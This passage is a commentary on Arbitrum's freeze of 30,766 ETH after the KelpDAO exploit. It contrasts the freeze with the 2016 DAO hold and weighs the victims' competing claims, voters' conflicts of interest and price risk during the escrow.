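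The freeze is very close to escrow pending a vote. EtherWorld's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* argues that the council gained time and left open who should get the money. That is mostly right about the victims but wrong about the attacker, who lost control of the ether at once and without a hearing. The council relied on information from law enforcement about who the attacker was. If that information was sound, there was little case against the freeze, and a week of debate beforehand would have let the attacker move the money. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, carried a post by Griff Green, a council member who had also been one of the volunteers in 2016. He wrote that the members had spent "countless hours" debating the technical, practical, ethical and political sides of the decision.

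The main difference from 2016 is in what happens if the voters never agree.

| | The DAO, 2016 | Arbitrum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the hold | The fund's own program, under a rule written before the theft | An elected council, two days after the theft |
| What ends it | The passing of time | A governance decision |
| Result of a deadlock | The attacker can take the money | The money stays frozen |
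| Who suffers from delay | The investors | The attacker and all the victims |

An open-ended freeze removes the attacker's best strategy but gives voters less reason to hurry. The delay hurts the victims, who cannot use their money either. As in the canal dispute, those least able to wait may accept a poor settlement.

The victims' claims can also conflict. The frozen ether was worth only about 24% of what the attackers took. If everyone with a claim shared it in proportion to their losses, each would recover about that fraction, but people who can trace their money to this particular ether might argue that it is theirs alone. The freeze does not settle that dispute. Some of the network's voters may also have an interest in the outcome, because they lost money in the theft or hold a stake in a service that did. A panel that decides who gets property in escrow should exclude members with a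 claim to it, or at least require them to disclose that claim.

The price of ether can also change during the freeze. If it fell by 20%, the council's 30,766 ether would be worth about $57 million. Converting it to dollars on the first day would have protected claimants who measure their losses in dollars, but angered those who wanted their ether back. The water department would have the same choice if the disputed block could be sold and the proceeds set aside. It should ask both sides on the first day whether they want the property kept or sold, before either knows which way the price will move.
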